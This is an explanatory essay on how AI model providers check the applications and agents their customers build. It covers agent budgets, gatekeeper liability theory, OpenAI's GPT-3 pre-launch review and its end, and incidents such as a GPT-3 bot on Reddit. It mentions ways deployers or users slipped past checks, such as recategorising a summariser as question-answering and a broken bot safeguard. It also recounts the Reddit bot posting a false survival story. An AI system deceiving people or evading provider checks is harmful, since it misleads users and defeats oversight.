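# How AI model providers vet the applications and agents their customers build

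## Providers, deployers and the points at which a deployment can be checked

Most businesses that put AI into a product use a model that another company trained. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others train large AI models, run them in data centres and charge these businesses for sending requests to the models. The businesses build the products the public encounters, such as tutoring apps, insurance-claims processors or programs that order stock.

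The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it. The deployer is the customer that builds a product on the model and puts it to use, and the end user is whoever uses that product. Providers have rules about what deployers may build. Since 2020, when OpenAI began requiring its approval for each GPT-3 application before launch, providers have tried different ways of checking whether deployers follow these rules. How well these checks can work depends a good deal on where the provider stands in the chain and what it can see from there.

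### From provider to end user

The AI supply chain is a network. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model companies and used software to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, model providers, application builders and the businesses that buy from them, but it misses private deals. One firm often holds several roles. OpenAI, for instance, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. "Provider" and "deployer" therefore describe a company's role in a given transaction.

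Knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the company that trains a model knows its limitations and typical failures but does not know how anyone will use it. The deployer adapts the model to a particular job, often with less technical skill than the provider. The user knows the job best but may know nothing of the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues add a "recipient", who is affected by the system but had no part in producing it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes much the same split, with expertise and resources at the model company and knowledge of the context further down the chain. The basic difficulty in vetting is that the provider can cut off a deployer's access to its model but is poorly placed to know what the deployer is doing with it.

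(European law uses the same words differently. Under the EU's AI Act, as Reed and colleagues note with some irritation, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that develops the system, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore be a "provider" in Brussels and a deployer in the sense used here.)

Many deployers reach a model through a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, and hold their account there. Others use a model-access intermediary, a router or reseller that passes requests on to models run by someone else. The provider may then see one large account in the reseller's name and none of the firms behind it. The deployer, meanwhile, can be wrong about which model it is buying. *KBF* (2026) presents a test for this, in which an auditor asks factual questions near the limit of a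 given model's knowledge and statistically compares the results with those from the genuine model. Of the 28 reseller services audited, seven did not match the model they advertised, and the mismatches clustered among those selling Anthropic's premium Claude models.

### What passes through the API

The API is the interface through which a deployer's software sends requests to the provider's model and receives responses. A request usually contains the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions; the material to work on, such as an end user's question; and descriptions of any available tools, such as a calendar or a payment service. The response contains either text or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details, such as the amount of a payment and the account to send it to.

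A tool call has no effect until software carries it out. Unless the provider runs the tool on its own servers, this is the job of the deployer's orchestration code, which reads the call, carries it out or refuses to, and puts the result into the next request. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this code a "wrapper" around the provider's model and the outside services that act as tools, which the deployer does not necessarily own.

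An agent is a system that repeats this loop many times, using tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input between steps. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic the less its behaviour is specified, the more it works towards goals, the more directly it affects the world and the longer the period over which it can act. They do not count a language model on its own as an agent, but it becomes part of one when someone adds tools, memory and a way of planning. If the model is rented, the deployer usually adds these.

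### Agent configurations and bounded agents

An agent configuration consists of the instructions, tools, permissions, budgets, stopping rules and approval steps that a deployer chooses when building an agent. A bounded agent is configured with a limited task, limited resources and a point at which it stops.

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to restock its warehouse. The instructions are to keep two weeks' supply of every product. The agent has tools for reading the inventory, looking up prices and placing orders. It may spend $5,000 a day, and a manager must approve any new supplier. A morning's run might go like this:

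1. The orchestration code sends the provider's model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the stock report.
2. The response is a tool call to order 40 cartons of packing tape, for $600, from a supplier the wholesaler already uses.
3. The code checks the supplier against its list and the price against what remains of the $5,000. Both pass, so it places the order, subtracts $600 and reports the result in its next request.
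4. The next response is an order for gloves from a cheaper firm that is not on the list. The code holds the order and sends the manager a message.
5. Once the shelves are covered or the money has run out, the code stops sending requests.

The checks in steps 3 and 4 run on the wholesaler's computers. The system prompt may mention the $5,000 cap, but the orchestration code enforces it, and the provider does not usually receive that code.

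A model may not follow an instruction, so it matters where a limit is enforced. *Bounded Agents* (2026) puts the ceilings in the infrastructure around the agent, which sets them at the start of a session and tracks them. The agent cannot negotiate them. They include limits on computing cost, irreversible effects and how far one agent may pass work down to others. In the software that *Concordat* (2026) describes, a model can request a human decision but cannot make it, because the application supplies the approver. The software counts tool calls and tokens (the small units of text by which providers meter use) automatically, but it has no data on model prices, so the application has to enter the dollar amounts. In an early version, a bug let agents continue after a dollar budget had run out, so anyone reading a configuration for that version would have seen a spending limit that the software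 did not enforce. The developers fixed the bug in the next release.

Limits on single actions are not enough either, because an agent can stay within the limit every time and still do a great deal of damage. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives each action *a* a magnitude *v(a)*, such as the size of a refund, and sets a ceiling κ. The agent may take any action with *v(a)* ≤ κ, and anything larger goes to a person. With κ at $800, an agent could place fifty orders of $790, or $39,500 in total, none of which a person reviews. The wholesaler's daily cap closes this gap by limiting the sum of *v(a)* over the day. Besides saving money, a budget sets a mechanical point at which the agent must stop, hand over to a person or undo what it did. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, values budgets for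 this reason.

These limits make agents less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a locked-down scope for straightforward jobs such as claims processing and customer service, while accepting that the result is far less general than an open-ended assistant. Still, such controls are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found settings in 16 production systems for which tools, files and networks an agent could touch. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts with network access off. The settings are most often in a configuration file, so a deployer can usually show them to a provider, but the file does not show whether the running agent follows them.

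### Four points at which a provider can check

A provider can check a deployer at sign-up, before launch, while the application runs and after a complaint. Early checks can prevent more harm, but the provider has less information to base them on.

At sign-up, a provider can check only the customer, because the application may not exist yet. The usual model is banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to form a reasonable belief about who each client is. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers could vet people in a similar way before giving them access to models with dangerous uses. Such a check can reveal a false identity or a previously banned customer, and it can record what the customer says it intends to build, but it cannot reveal what the customer goes on to build. Customers can also evade the rules. When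 banks had to report transactions over $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments across days or accounts, and a deployer could similarly spread an agent's work over several accounts. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that scale is a further problem. Identity checks on those who rent computers to train models deal with a few large customers and long jobs, whereas an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Knowing who opened an account therefore tells the provider little about the source or purpose of any one request.

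In a pre-launch review, the provider can ask what the application is for, read the system prompt and the list of tools, and try the application out. Of the four checks, this one is the most likely to catch a restocking agent with no spending cap before it has spent anything. Chan and colleagues argue that tests on a model before release miss the risks that arise later, when someone connects it to tools or builds a planning loop around it. A review of the finished application can cover those risks. But the same reasoning is an argument against relying on the review for long, since the deployer can add a tool the day after approval. Reed and colleagues note that even an unaltered agent's behaviour can shift through accumulated interaction. Somebody therefore has to check later that what is running still matches what the deployer submitted.

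Monitoring is the inspection of requests and responses once an application is live. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which considers what the law might require of model companies when others modify their models, lists vetting and monitoring as separate duties. Monitoring covers what the application actually sends, and a provider can automate it. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring is best suited to breaches of clear rules, such as a forbidden activity, use of a tool the agent should not have, or usage over a set limit. It can also detect patterns across many agents whose actions look harmless individually, such as several sellers' agents raising prices together. It does not require the provider to keep records, much as a chat service can delete abusive messages without storing everyone's conversations.

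Monitoring lacks context, so an order for 40 cartons of tape looks the same whether or not a cap applies to it. Providers also do not look for everything they forbid. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) acknowledges that companies which keep their models on their own servers can review an account's behaviour and revoke access, but it also finds that model companies had no technical safeguards for some of the terms in their contracts.

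A complaint gives the provider evidence from outside its own systems. A supplier can report receiving three hundred orders in an hour, for example, which may be hard to spot in the API traffic. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator who hears from third parties about an agent running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to an "agent card" listing the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and ask the company serving the agent to investigate or shut it down. Logs then help show whose choices led to the incident.

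This works only if the complainant can tell that an agent was involved and whose model it used, and if the logs still exist. Under a contract with zero data retention, the provider does not store the customer's requests and responses. Some harms also produce no complainant. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period, and any bias in its choices may be visible only across all its decisions. When somebody does complain, the damage has usually already happened.

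### Kraakman's conditions

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gives the standard legal account of when to make one private party responsible for preventing another's wrongdoing. A gatekeeper is a party that can prevent misconduct by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs, and gatekeeper liability penalises it for failing to do so. Kraakman had mainly accountants and lawyers in mind. A company that wants to publish false accounts, for example, still needs an auditor's signature.

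Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes and applies to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it. Where they do, it is simpler to punish the wrongdoer.
2. Private incentives to prevent the misconduct are missing or inadequate. A firm that already turns such customers away for its own reasons does not need a law to make it.
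3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences and market alternatives. An auditor's refusal achieves little if the company can find a more obliging auditor, or manage without an audit.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, including the added difficulty of dealing with a gatekeeper that has a duty to police.

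The word "induce" in the fourth condition matters because a firm may have reasons not to look for misconduct. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reviews research on employers who are liable for their employees' wrongs. Monitoring helps such an employer prevent misconduct, but it also produces evidence that can make the employer liable for whatever it fails to prevent, so the employer may monitor too little or not at all. Employers are not gatekeepers, but a company that rents out AI can face a similar problem. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) noted that under the EU rules of the time, a cloud provider that actively watched its customers might lose its legal protection as a host, and so might prefer to "play dumb". *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) raises the same concern about a "head-in-the-sand" approach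 among gatekeepers generally, and also about the influence of strong ties to clients.

Gatekeepers also differ in how closely they deal with the people they police. In Kraakman's terms, as Zittrain explains them, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches and influences a client through a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports what it finds to the authorities. A provider that checks identity at sign-up is acting as a bouncer. If it also followed how an agent's configuration changes from month to month, it would be acting as a chaperone, which costs far more per customer.

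Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the theory treats the people gatekeepers check only as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights. The objection also applies to model providers, since most deployers they review will have done nothing wrong. The theory also concerns legal duties, whereas a provider may vet its customers voluntarily. In that case there is no need to show that its private incentives are too weak, but it must still be able to stop misconduct and to detect it at a cost it can afford. It also needs permission to inspect. *The New Gatekeepers* observes that large firms that regulators make responsible for policing their business partners have to write a right of inspection into their contracts.

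## OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications before launch

From 2020 until late 2022, OpenAI got permission to inspect products built on GPT-3 by requiring deployers to ask for its approval before launching them.

GPT-3 was a language model that continued whatever text it received. A deployer could apply it to almost any task in English by putting a few examples before the user's text, so the same model could summarise customer complaints, tell stories or hold a conversation. OpenAI admitted that it could not anticipate everything people would build with it.

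### Why OpenAI sold access and reviewed applications

OpenAI had released GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for anyone to download. When OpenAI (2020) launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and sold access through an API. It gave three reasons. The revenue would help pay for its research. The models were also so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used a published copy. Finally, an API would let OpenAI narrow or withdraw access if an application turned out to be harmful. It had worried that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation, which is hard to prevent once a model is public.

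OpenAI therefore began with a private beta, limited access to customers and uses it had approved, and made what it called a production review mandatory before any application went live. In an FAQ that it last updated on 18 September 2020, it listed the questions its reviewers asked:

1. Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is it?
4. What does the deployer plan to do about misuse?
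5. Who are the end users?

OpenAI backed up the fourth question by saying it would cut off applications that caused or were meant to cause harm, such as harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their end users. A deployer with good intentions could therefore lose access because of what its users might do.

The second question was whether the application was open-ended or constrained, which OpenAI called a key factor in approval. An open-ended application lets people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, without obstacles. A clear example is a website that returns an essay on whatever the visitor types. A constrained application uses the model for a narrow job. Viable, an early customer, used GPT-3 to identify themes in customer feedback and write short summaries of them, which would be of little use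 to a propagandist.

OpenAI said a deployer could make a text generator safer by having a person check the output, restricting who may use the application, filtering or editing the output, capping the length of inputs and outputs, limiting the application to certain topics, or monitoring its use. Most of these constraints make misuse slow or awkward. For example, if a person has to read every message before it goes out, a spammer can send messages only as fast as that person reads. Because the constraints are all features of the deployer's product rather than the model, OpenAI had to ask the deployer how the product worked.

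### Which applications needed approval

A deployer needed OpenAI's approval to serve the API's output to more than five people. An OpenAI employee stated the rule on the company's developer forum after a user asked whether it applied to a program that only formatted documents. Internal teams and outside beta testers counted toward that limit, as did the general public. The rule also covered applications that used GPT-3 only to search text and generated none.

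The review requirement also covered applications that never showed GPT-3's text to users. Another user in the same thread had a program in which GPT-3 guessed which musician a public comment was about. The server looked the name up in a database, tagged the comment and discarded GPT-3's text. The employee replied that this still needed a review because a live application was relying on the output.

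In *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, Garg told fellow developers that they had to apply again for each new feature, even in a product OpenAI had already approved. In-house testing needed no approval if it stayed within the five-user limit.

These thresholds made sense for a company that wanted to leave experimenters alone, but OpenAI relied on deployers to comply with them. It could not tell from an API request how many people would read the result, or whether the feature that sent the request was new.

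### The form, field by field

Deployers applied through an online form, the Pre-Launch Review Request. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

The form began with the applicant's name, the email address on the API account, a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website. People without a company could enter "Personal Usage", so hobbyists could apply too.

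The next group of fields covered the use case. The deployer confirmed that it had read OpenAI's guidelines, described the application in a few lines, ticked the API features it used and picked the category that fitted best. It also had to estimate how much it would use the model. The form included prices to help: $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the most capable GPT-3 model, or about ten times as many from the cheaper curie. The deployer had to describe its plans for growth too. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a guide for programmers that goes through the process with a sample application, explains that this was because the review helped OpenAI plan its computing capacity as well as prevent misuse. The estimate also helped with policing, because a deployer whose product outgrew its quota had to ask for more, which gave OpenAI a second look at the product.

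The form next required a demonstration video, of no more than two minutes per feature, showing the application handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. This was the only part of the form in which OpenAI saw the software working. It was a good idea because it could reveal problems that a written description would not, such as a homework helper that answers a request for racist jokes. But the deployer chose the inappropriate input and could re-record the video if the application handled it badly, so a reviewer might learn only that the application had refused one bad request on one occasion.

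The deployer also stated the maximum length of the end user's input and of the model's output. The input length counted only the characters that the user typed, not the instructions that the deployer's software added. OpenAI asked about those instructions, the equivalent of today's system prompt, in a separate question. Deployers did not have to share every prompt, and a few illustrative examples were enough, so OpenAI was approving applications after seeing only a sample of what they would tell the model to do.

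In another field, applicants described who would use the application, such as large businesses, academics or entrepreneurs, and the terms of any free trial. Free trials matter because anyone can sign up for one, including people who would never pay or give a real name.

The last substantial field was about safeguards. OpenAI suggested mentioning rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can make in a given time), limits on topics and length, content filters, human checks on the output, monitoring, the handling of personal data, and telling users that a machine wrote the text. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) said the company would not let an application go live without measures such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or human involvement. The form ended by inviting feedback, for instance on what had been hardest to build.

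In jkane's forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a prospective applicant asked how much technical detail to provide and whether originality counted. An OpenAI employee replied that the review was about safety and that a high-level summary of the system should be enough. The employee added that OpenAI tried to explain its refusals so that people could fix their products and get approved.

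### A review of the declared design

OpenAI did not receive the program itself during this process. It received a description, a video and some sample prompts, and the application then ran on a computer the deployer chose. Garg compared the review to Apple's for its App Store but noted that OpenAI did not host the applications. Apple receives the software and distributes it.

OpenAI therefore approved the design that a deployer described. Checking the design was still useful because it could reveal many faults. A reviewer could see that an application posted text to the internet with nobody reading it first, had no rate limit, or belonged to a category OpenAI did not allow. An honest deployer who had never thought about spammers would have to do so to fill in the form. But the reviewer could not tell whether the code enforced the rate limit stated on the form, whether the filter worked, or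 whether the prompts would be the same a week later.

Heavy use widened the gap between what a reviewer saw before launch, a couple of minutes of video per feature, and what an application produced afterward. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, which was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. If all of those words came from the live applications, each produced about 15 million a day on average.

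OpenAI knew that the form was not enough, and said at the time that it also watched for signs of misuse and "red teamed" applications, meaning that its staff deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses. It had also built a content filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and had set it to be overcautious. Red-teaming is the only one of these methods that tests the running product independently of what the deployer says about it. OpenAI did not say how many of the 300 applications it had tested this way.

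### Which uses OpenAI allowed

Reviewers used guidelines that sorted use cases into those OpenAI would almost always approve, those it judged case by case, and those it disallowed. OpenAI's definition of safety, as quoted by Tingiris, covered distress and misinformation as well as injury and death.

The sample application in *Exploring GPT-3* answered questions using only a file of answers that its developer had supplied. Tingiris put it in the "almost always approvable" category because its scope was narrow and its responses were not open-ended, but warned that approval was not guaranteed, since OpenAI decided on every application individually.

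The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that on 26 February 2021 the company clarified that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not permissible. Two weeks later it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case category. A tweet generator is a small, constrained product by most of the measures on the form, with short inputs and even shorter outputs, but it can produce the posts someone needs to run a thousand fake accounts.

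It was not easy to tell which applications the rules covered. In the forum thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a developer asked whether the ban would also cover a writing assistant that made suggestions as the user typed. Another user thought not, because the person would be supplying the raw material. That reading is plausible, but it came from a fellow customer. In jkane's thread, someone noticed that a developer might get around OpenAI's limits on summarising text by uploading the text as a reference document and using the question-answering feature to ask what it says. The application would produce the same summary but fall into a different category.

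The guidelines influenced what companies built. Chris Lu, a co-founder of Copy.ai, recalls in Sacra's *Where did Copy.ai initially gain traction* that the founders made about five prototypes in a month after GPT-3 came out. OpenAI had many restrictions at the time but was open to short-form uses, and Copy.ai ended up selling short marketing copy.

#### Chatbots

Chatbots caused the most argument. OpenAI wanted them to have a clear business purpose or other definite value to the user. It occasionally approved bots for social conversation, but only if the deployer could reliably keep them to a few set topics. It did not allow flirtatious, romantic or sexual bots, and it held general friendship bots to what it called a "very high bar".

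Even people who had read the rules were unsure whether such a bot could ever meet that standard. In the forum thread *Safety guidance*, the developer of an open-ended chatbot called Raven asked how OpenAI would treat conversations with children. Someone who appears to be an OpenAI employee replied that open-ended chatbots were a disallowed use. Two developers then quoted the documentation and concluded that OpenAI did not forbid open-ended bots but scrutinised them very closely.

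Raven made at least a dozen requests to GPT-3 for every chat message, and its developer expected the rate limits to rule it out. Another user had asked OpenAI about this and gathered that many requests were acceptable if they improved a single answer. As that user understood it, OpenAI was worried about outsiders' scripts running up huge bills, or a model that kept generating text without feedback from a person.

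Others objected to the rules themselves. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that a change in the guidelines had ruled out an application halfway through its development. Someone replied by quoting OpenAI's documentation, which listed dangers such as false medical information, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. The developer answered that these hardly applied to a character in a game, and suspected that the ban on romantic bots was there to spare OpenAI embarrassment. The objection has some merit, because the documented risks depend a great deal on context, which the ban on romantic bots ignored. But another participant in the thread had built a general-knowledge bot without content filters, and it had been giving good advice about holidays in Hawaii until the participant asked it whether using a certain racist word was racist. The bot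 said no, and gave the same answer each time the question was reworded.

#### AI21's alternative

AI21, an Israeli company that also sells access to its own language models, dealt with the same risks through rules alone. Its *Responsible use* guidelines, as they stood in 2024, let deployers that followed them launch without further approval. The main rule barred applications from automatically posting generated text on a public site where more than 100 people might see it. A bot could post in a seven-person Slack channel, but a Twitter bot needed a human to check each tweet before it went out. A customer-service bot could talk to any number of people, as long as it talked to each separately.

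AI21's rule was more precise than OpenAI's ban on tweet generators as a category, because it targeted what makes them dangerous, which is publishing to a large audience without human review. It allowed useful products that OpenAI would have refused. But AI21 had no obvious way to know whether anyone read the tweets before they were posted, because the request that generates a tweet is the same either way.

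AI21 could check some of its other rules more easily. Unless the deployer was using a custom model, every prompt had to contain at least 60 characters written by the deployer rather than the user. This prevented deployers from passing users' text to the model with nothing added, which is the most open-ended design possible. It also gave AI21 something to look for, because a fixed instruction normally recurs across requests. An application with more than 100 users a month also needed a way for them to report harmful text, so AI21 was relying partly on complaints to catch what nobody had reviewed in advance.

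### Three applications that got into trouble

#### Philosopher AI and the Reddit bot

In the autumn of 2020, an account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million members, posting about once a minute. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) describes many of the answers as harmless, including a popular story about people who live in lift shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. When someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the account told a false story of having been saved by parents, teachers and friends, which drew heartfelt responses and 157 upvotes.

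The writer Philip Winston noticed how quickly the posts appeared and thought their style resembled GPT-3's. A Reddit user called Wiskkey then recognised the text's structure as that of Philosopher AI, a GPT-3 application that wrote short essays on any subject a visitor entered. Some posts still contained the label "Phil. AI:". Wiskkey told the application's developer, Murat Ayfer, who confirmed the source. Ayfer said that the bot detection seemed to be broken and promised to fix it immediately, and the posts then stopped.

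Outsiders discovered the Philosopher AI bot by reading Reddit. The Next Web does not report whether OpenAI had reviewed Philosopher AI, but a review would probably not have prevented the episode. Whoever ran the bot was apparently using Ayfer's application and did not need an OpenAI account. Ayfer had a safeguard against automated use, which OpenAI's fourth question was meant to elicit. It would have looked good on a form, but it wasn't working. AI21's rule about checking posts would not have helped much either, because it binds deployers, and the person posting to Reddit was an end user of someone else's application.

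#### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, opened Project December to the public in 2020. Visitors could chat with ready-made characters, including a friendly one called Samantha, or design their own. Rohrer had built it with a borrowed beta-testing credential, so an identity check at sign-up would have covered the person who lent it to him rather than Rohrer himself.

It attracted little notice until July 2021, when the San Francisco Chronicle reported that a man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), Rohrer then asked OpenAI for more capacity to handle the new visitors. Within days of the Chronicle article, OpenAI had raised concerns that people could train their bots to be racist or overtly sexual, and set conditions, including an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused,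 and OpenAI began cutting off access. He posted the termination notice on 1 September. Ten days later, according to Gadgets 360 (2021), he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account that matched.

Press coverage and the deployer's own request for capacity prompted OpenAI to act on Project December, which had been public for about a year by then. The application was very open-ended, since users invented the characters and could talk to them about anything. Under the chatbot guidelines at the time, a reviewer who saw it before launch would very likely have rejected it. The weakness was in coverage, because a review can stop only the applications that someone submits.

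Rohrer thought OpenAI should not interfere. He argued that the users were consenting adults and that a conversation with a machine is about as private as a conversation can be, because no other person is involved. The privacy argument is a serious objection to the monitoring tool in particular because, unlike approving a design in advance, monitoring might require someone to read a grieving man's messages.

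#### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah startup, in which the player typed an action and a language model wrote what happened next. Latitude launched it on GPT-2 in December 2019 and moved it to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 and used the game in its marketing. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI learned from a new monitoring system in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

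Latitude gives a different order of events. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account, the company says it became aware in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it approached OpenAI. Each company has a reason to prefer its own version. Both may be right, because Latitude refers to published stories, while OpenAI's system looked at what players typed. Neither company credits a review before launch with finding the problem.

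Wired found that players had been pointing out since the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenarios, and Latitude had already banned some players over it. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but had exempted Latitude. A more detailed form would have made no difference here, because OpenAI already knew what kind of application this was and liked it enough to advertise it.

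On 26 April, Latitude began testing a filter without telling anyone. It blocked innocent phrases, most famously "8-year-old laptop", and it covered private stories as well as published ones. Latitude says that OpenAI had given it very little time to choose between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence normal in such games. An automatic system wrongly banned some players, sometimes for text they had not written. Players found unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used to train its version of the model, and Latitude says it later found that OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too. The game could therefore produce forbidden scenes unprompted.

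To satisfy OpenAI, Latitude also had staff read players' stories, which many players considered worse than the filter. Latitude stopped this practice in August 2021. By then a rival, NovelAI, had appeared. Utah Business reported that its chat server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement. NovelAI ran on GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI had no power over. Kraakman's third condition, that a gatekeeper can prevent misconduct whatever the wrongdoer's alternatives, was already failing for this kind of product in 2021.

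### The misuse OpenAI had expected

Even a perfect check of declared designs would have depended on OpenAI's guesses about what to look for, and the company acknowledged in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that some of these were wrong. It had written its guidelines mainly with misleading political content in mind. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies.

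OpenAI initially capped the amount of text an application could generate because people in earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of applications that generated longer text and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts which amplify misleading content might be the greater danger. For nearly two years, deployers had been filling in a field about maximum output, and some had designed their products around the answer. The ban on tweet generators remained easier to justify because it applied to short posts.

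OpenAI also conceded that it had been slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy on it. AI Dungeon seems to be an example. According to Latitude, OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit the sexual exploitation of children in stories only after the two companies had begun discussing what players were writing.

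## How and why the review was ended

OpenAI phased out the review between November 2021 and November 2022. At the start, developers had to join a waiting list to try GPT-3, and then needed a reviewer's approval before launching anything built on it. By the end, they could sign up, build a product and release it without telling OpenAI about it.

### The steps, November 2021 to November 2022

OpenAI removed the waiting list first. According to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), it had been reviewing developers before they could experiment. From 18 November 2021, developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021). Applications still needed approval before they went live, but OpenAI said it expected to keep streamlining that process.

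That week it also published content guidelines, which banned nine kinds of text, including hate, spam and malware. Steven Adler, who joined OpenAI in December 2020 to run product safety, recalls in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the company had no content policy when he arrived, only rules about use cases. A reviewer can apply a use-case rule, such as a ban on tweet generators, before anyone has used the application, but applying a content rule, such as a ban on hate speech, requires text to check, and there is very little of it until the application is running.

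On 9 March 2022, according to OpenAI's changelog, the company reorganised its guidelines into "App Review" and replaced the long request form with a simplified one. On 7 June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each, but deployers still had to wait for an answer.

Five days before that second change, OpenAI publicly recommended the practice it would drop within five months. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI, AI21 and another model provider, Cohere, urged providers to build systems for enforcing their usage guidelines. It said these "may include" rate limits, content filtering, "application approval prior to production access" and monitoring for anomalous activity. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all supplied supportive comments. Advance approval was evidently a respectable tool in mid-2022, but the statement did not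 commit OpenAI to keeping it, and the three companies expected their recommendations to change a good deal.

On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making deployers wait for review. They still had to submit a form, now titled App Registration, but they could launch as soon as they had sent it, provided the application complied with OpenAI's policies and sent end-user IDs.

The registration form asked for much less than the old one. OpenAI wanted a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes, ideally with a voiceover, showing what the application did, which parts of the API it used and who it was for. Deployers could also point out safety features. OpenAI said the recording needed no script or editing, since it wanted "just a sense of what you're trying to do". It no longer asked deployers to film the application handling an inappropriate input. They then confirmed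 that they met the two conditions or explained why they couldn't.

An end-user ID is a code, different for each person who uses an application, that the deployer's software attaches to its requests. (OpenAI now calls it a safety identifier.) Without these codes, a provider may be unable to tell one abusive user of a writing assistant from its 10,000 other users, and so may have to act against the whole application. It made sense for OpenAI to require the codes when it stopped reviewing applications before launch, but the requirement was brief. *Safety best practices* now recommends the codes without requiring them, so a deployer can launch with neither OpenAI's approval nor end-user IDs.

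Developers had mixed feelings about the October change. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one participant recalled long delays under the old system and was glad of the speed. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after release that they had misunderstood the rules. This risk is real, especially for honest deployers. Under the old system, they could get OpenAI's approval before spending much on marketing. Now they judged their own compliance, and OpenAI could still disagree after launch. When someone asked where to send questions before launch, nobody in the thread knew, although OpenAI had put an email address for that purpose on the registration form.

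Fifteen days later, on 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration as well. In a notice that a developer quoted in the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said that a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively, with less friction for developers. The developer asked whether this meant that OpenAI now allowed products that run on the end user's own API key, the secret code that ties requests to a paying account. The other participants weren't sure, and one doubted that OpenAI could ever detect whether a deployer was storing its users' keys. Under the old system, the developer could have described the product on a form and received a ruling.

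### How the November and March dates fit together

Some accounts date the end of the review to March 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published on 1 March that year, included "Removing our pre-launch review" in a list of changes. The same day, TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* reported that OpenAI "will" remove its current review process, which suggests that deployers were still waiting for review.

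But OpenAI introduced its list as changes made over the past six months, a period that began at the start of September 2022 and includes both the October and the November steps. The spokesperson TechCrunch quoted also described the change as already made, saying "we've moved" from vetting in advance to detecting problems afterwards. The requirement therefore ended on 9 November 2022, and OpenAI announced this to a wider audience in March 2023, alongside new models and friendlier terms. In between, on 15 February, it merged its rules on use cases and content into a single usage policy.

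Even some customers were slow to learn of the November change. In the forum thread *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, a developer who had been waiting nearly two months for approval asked for help. Someone replied that OpenAI had ended application review the month before.

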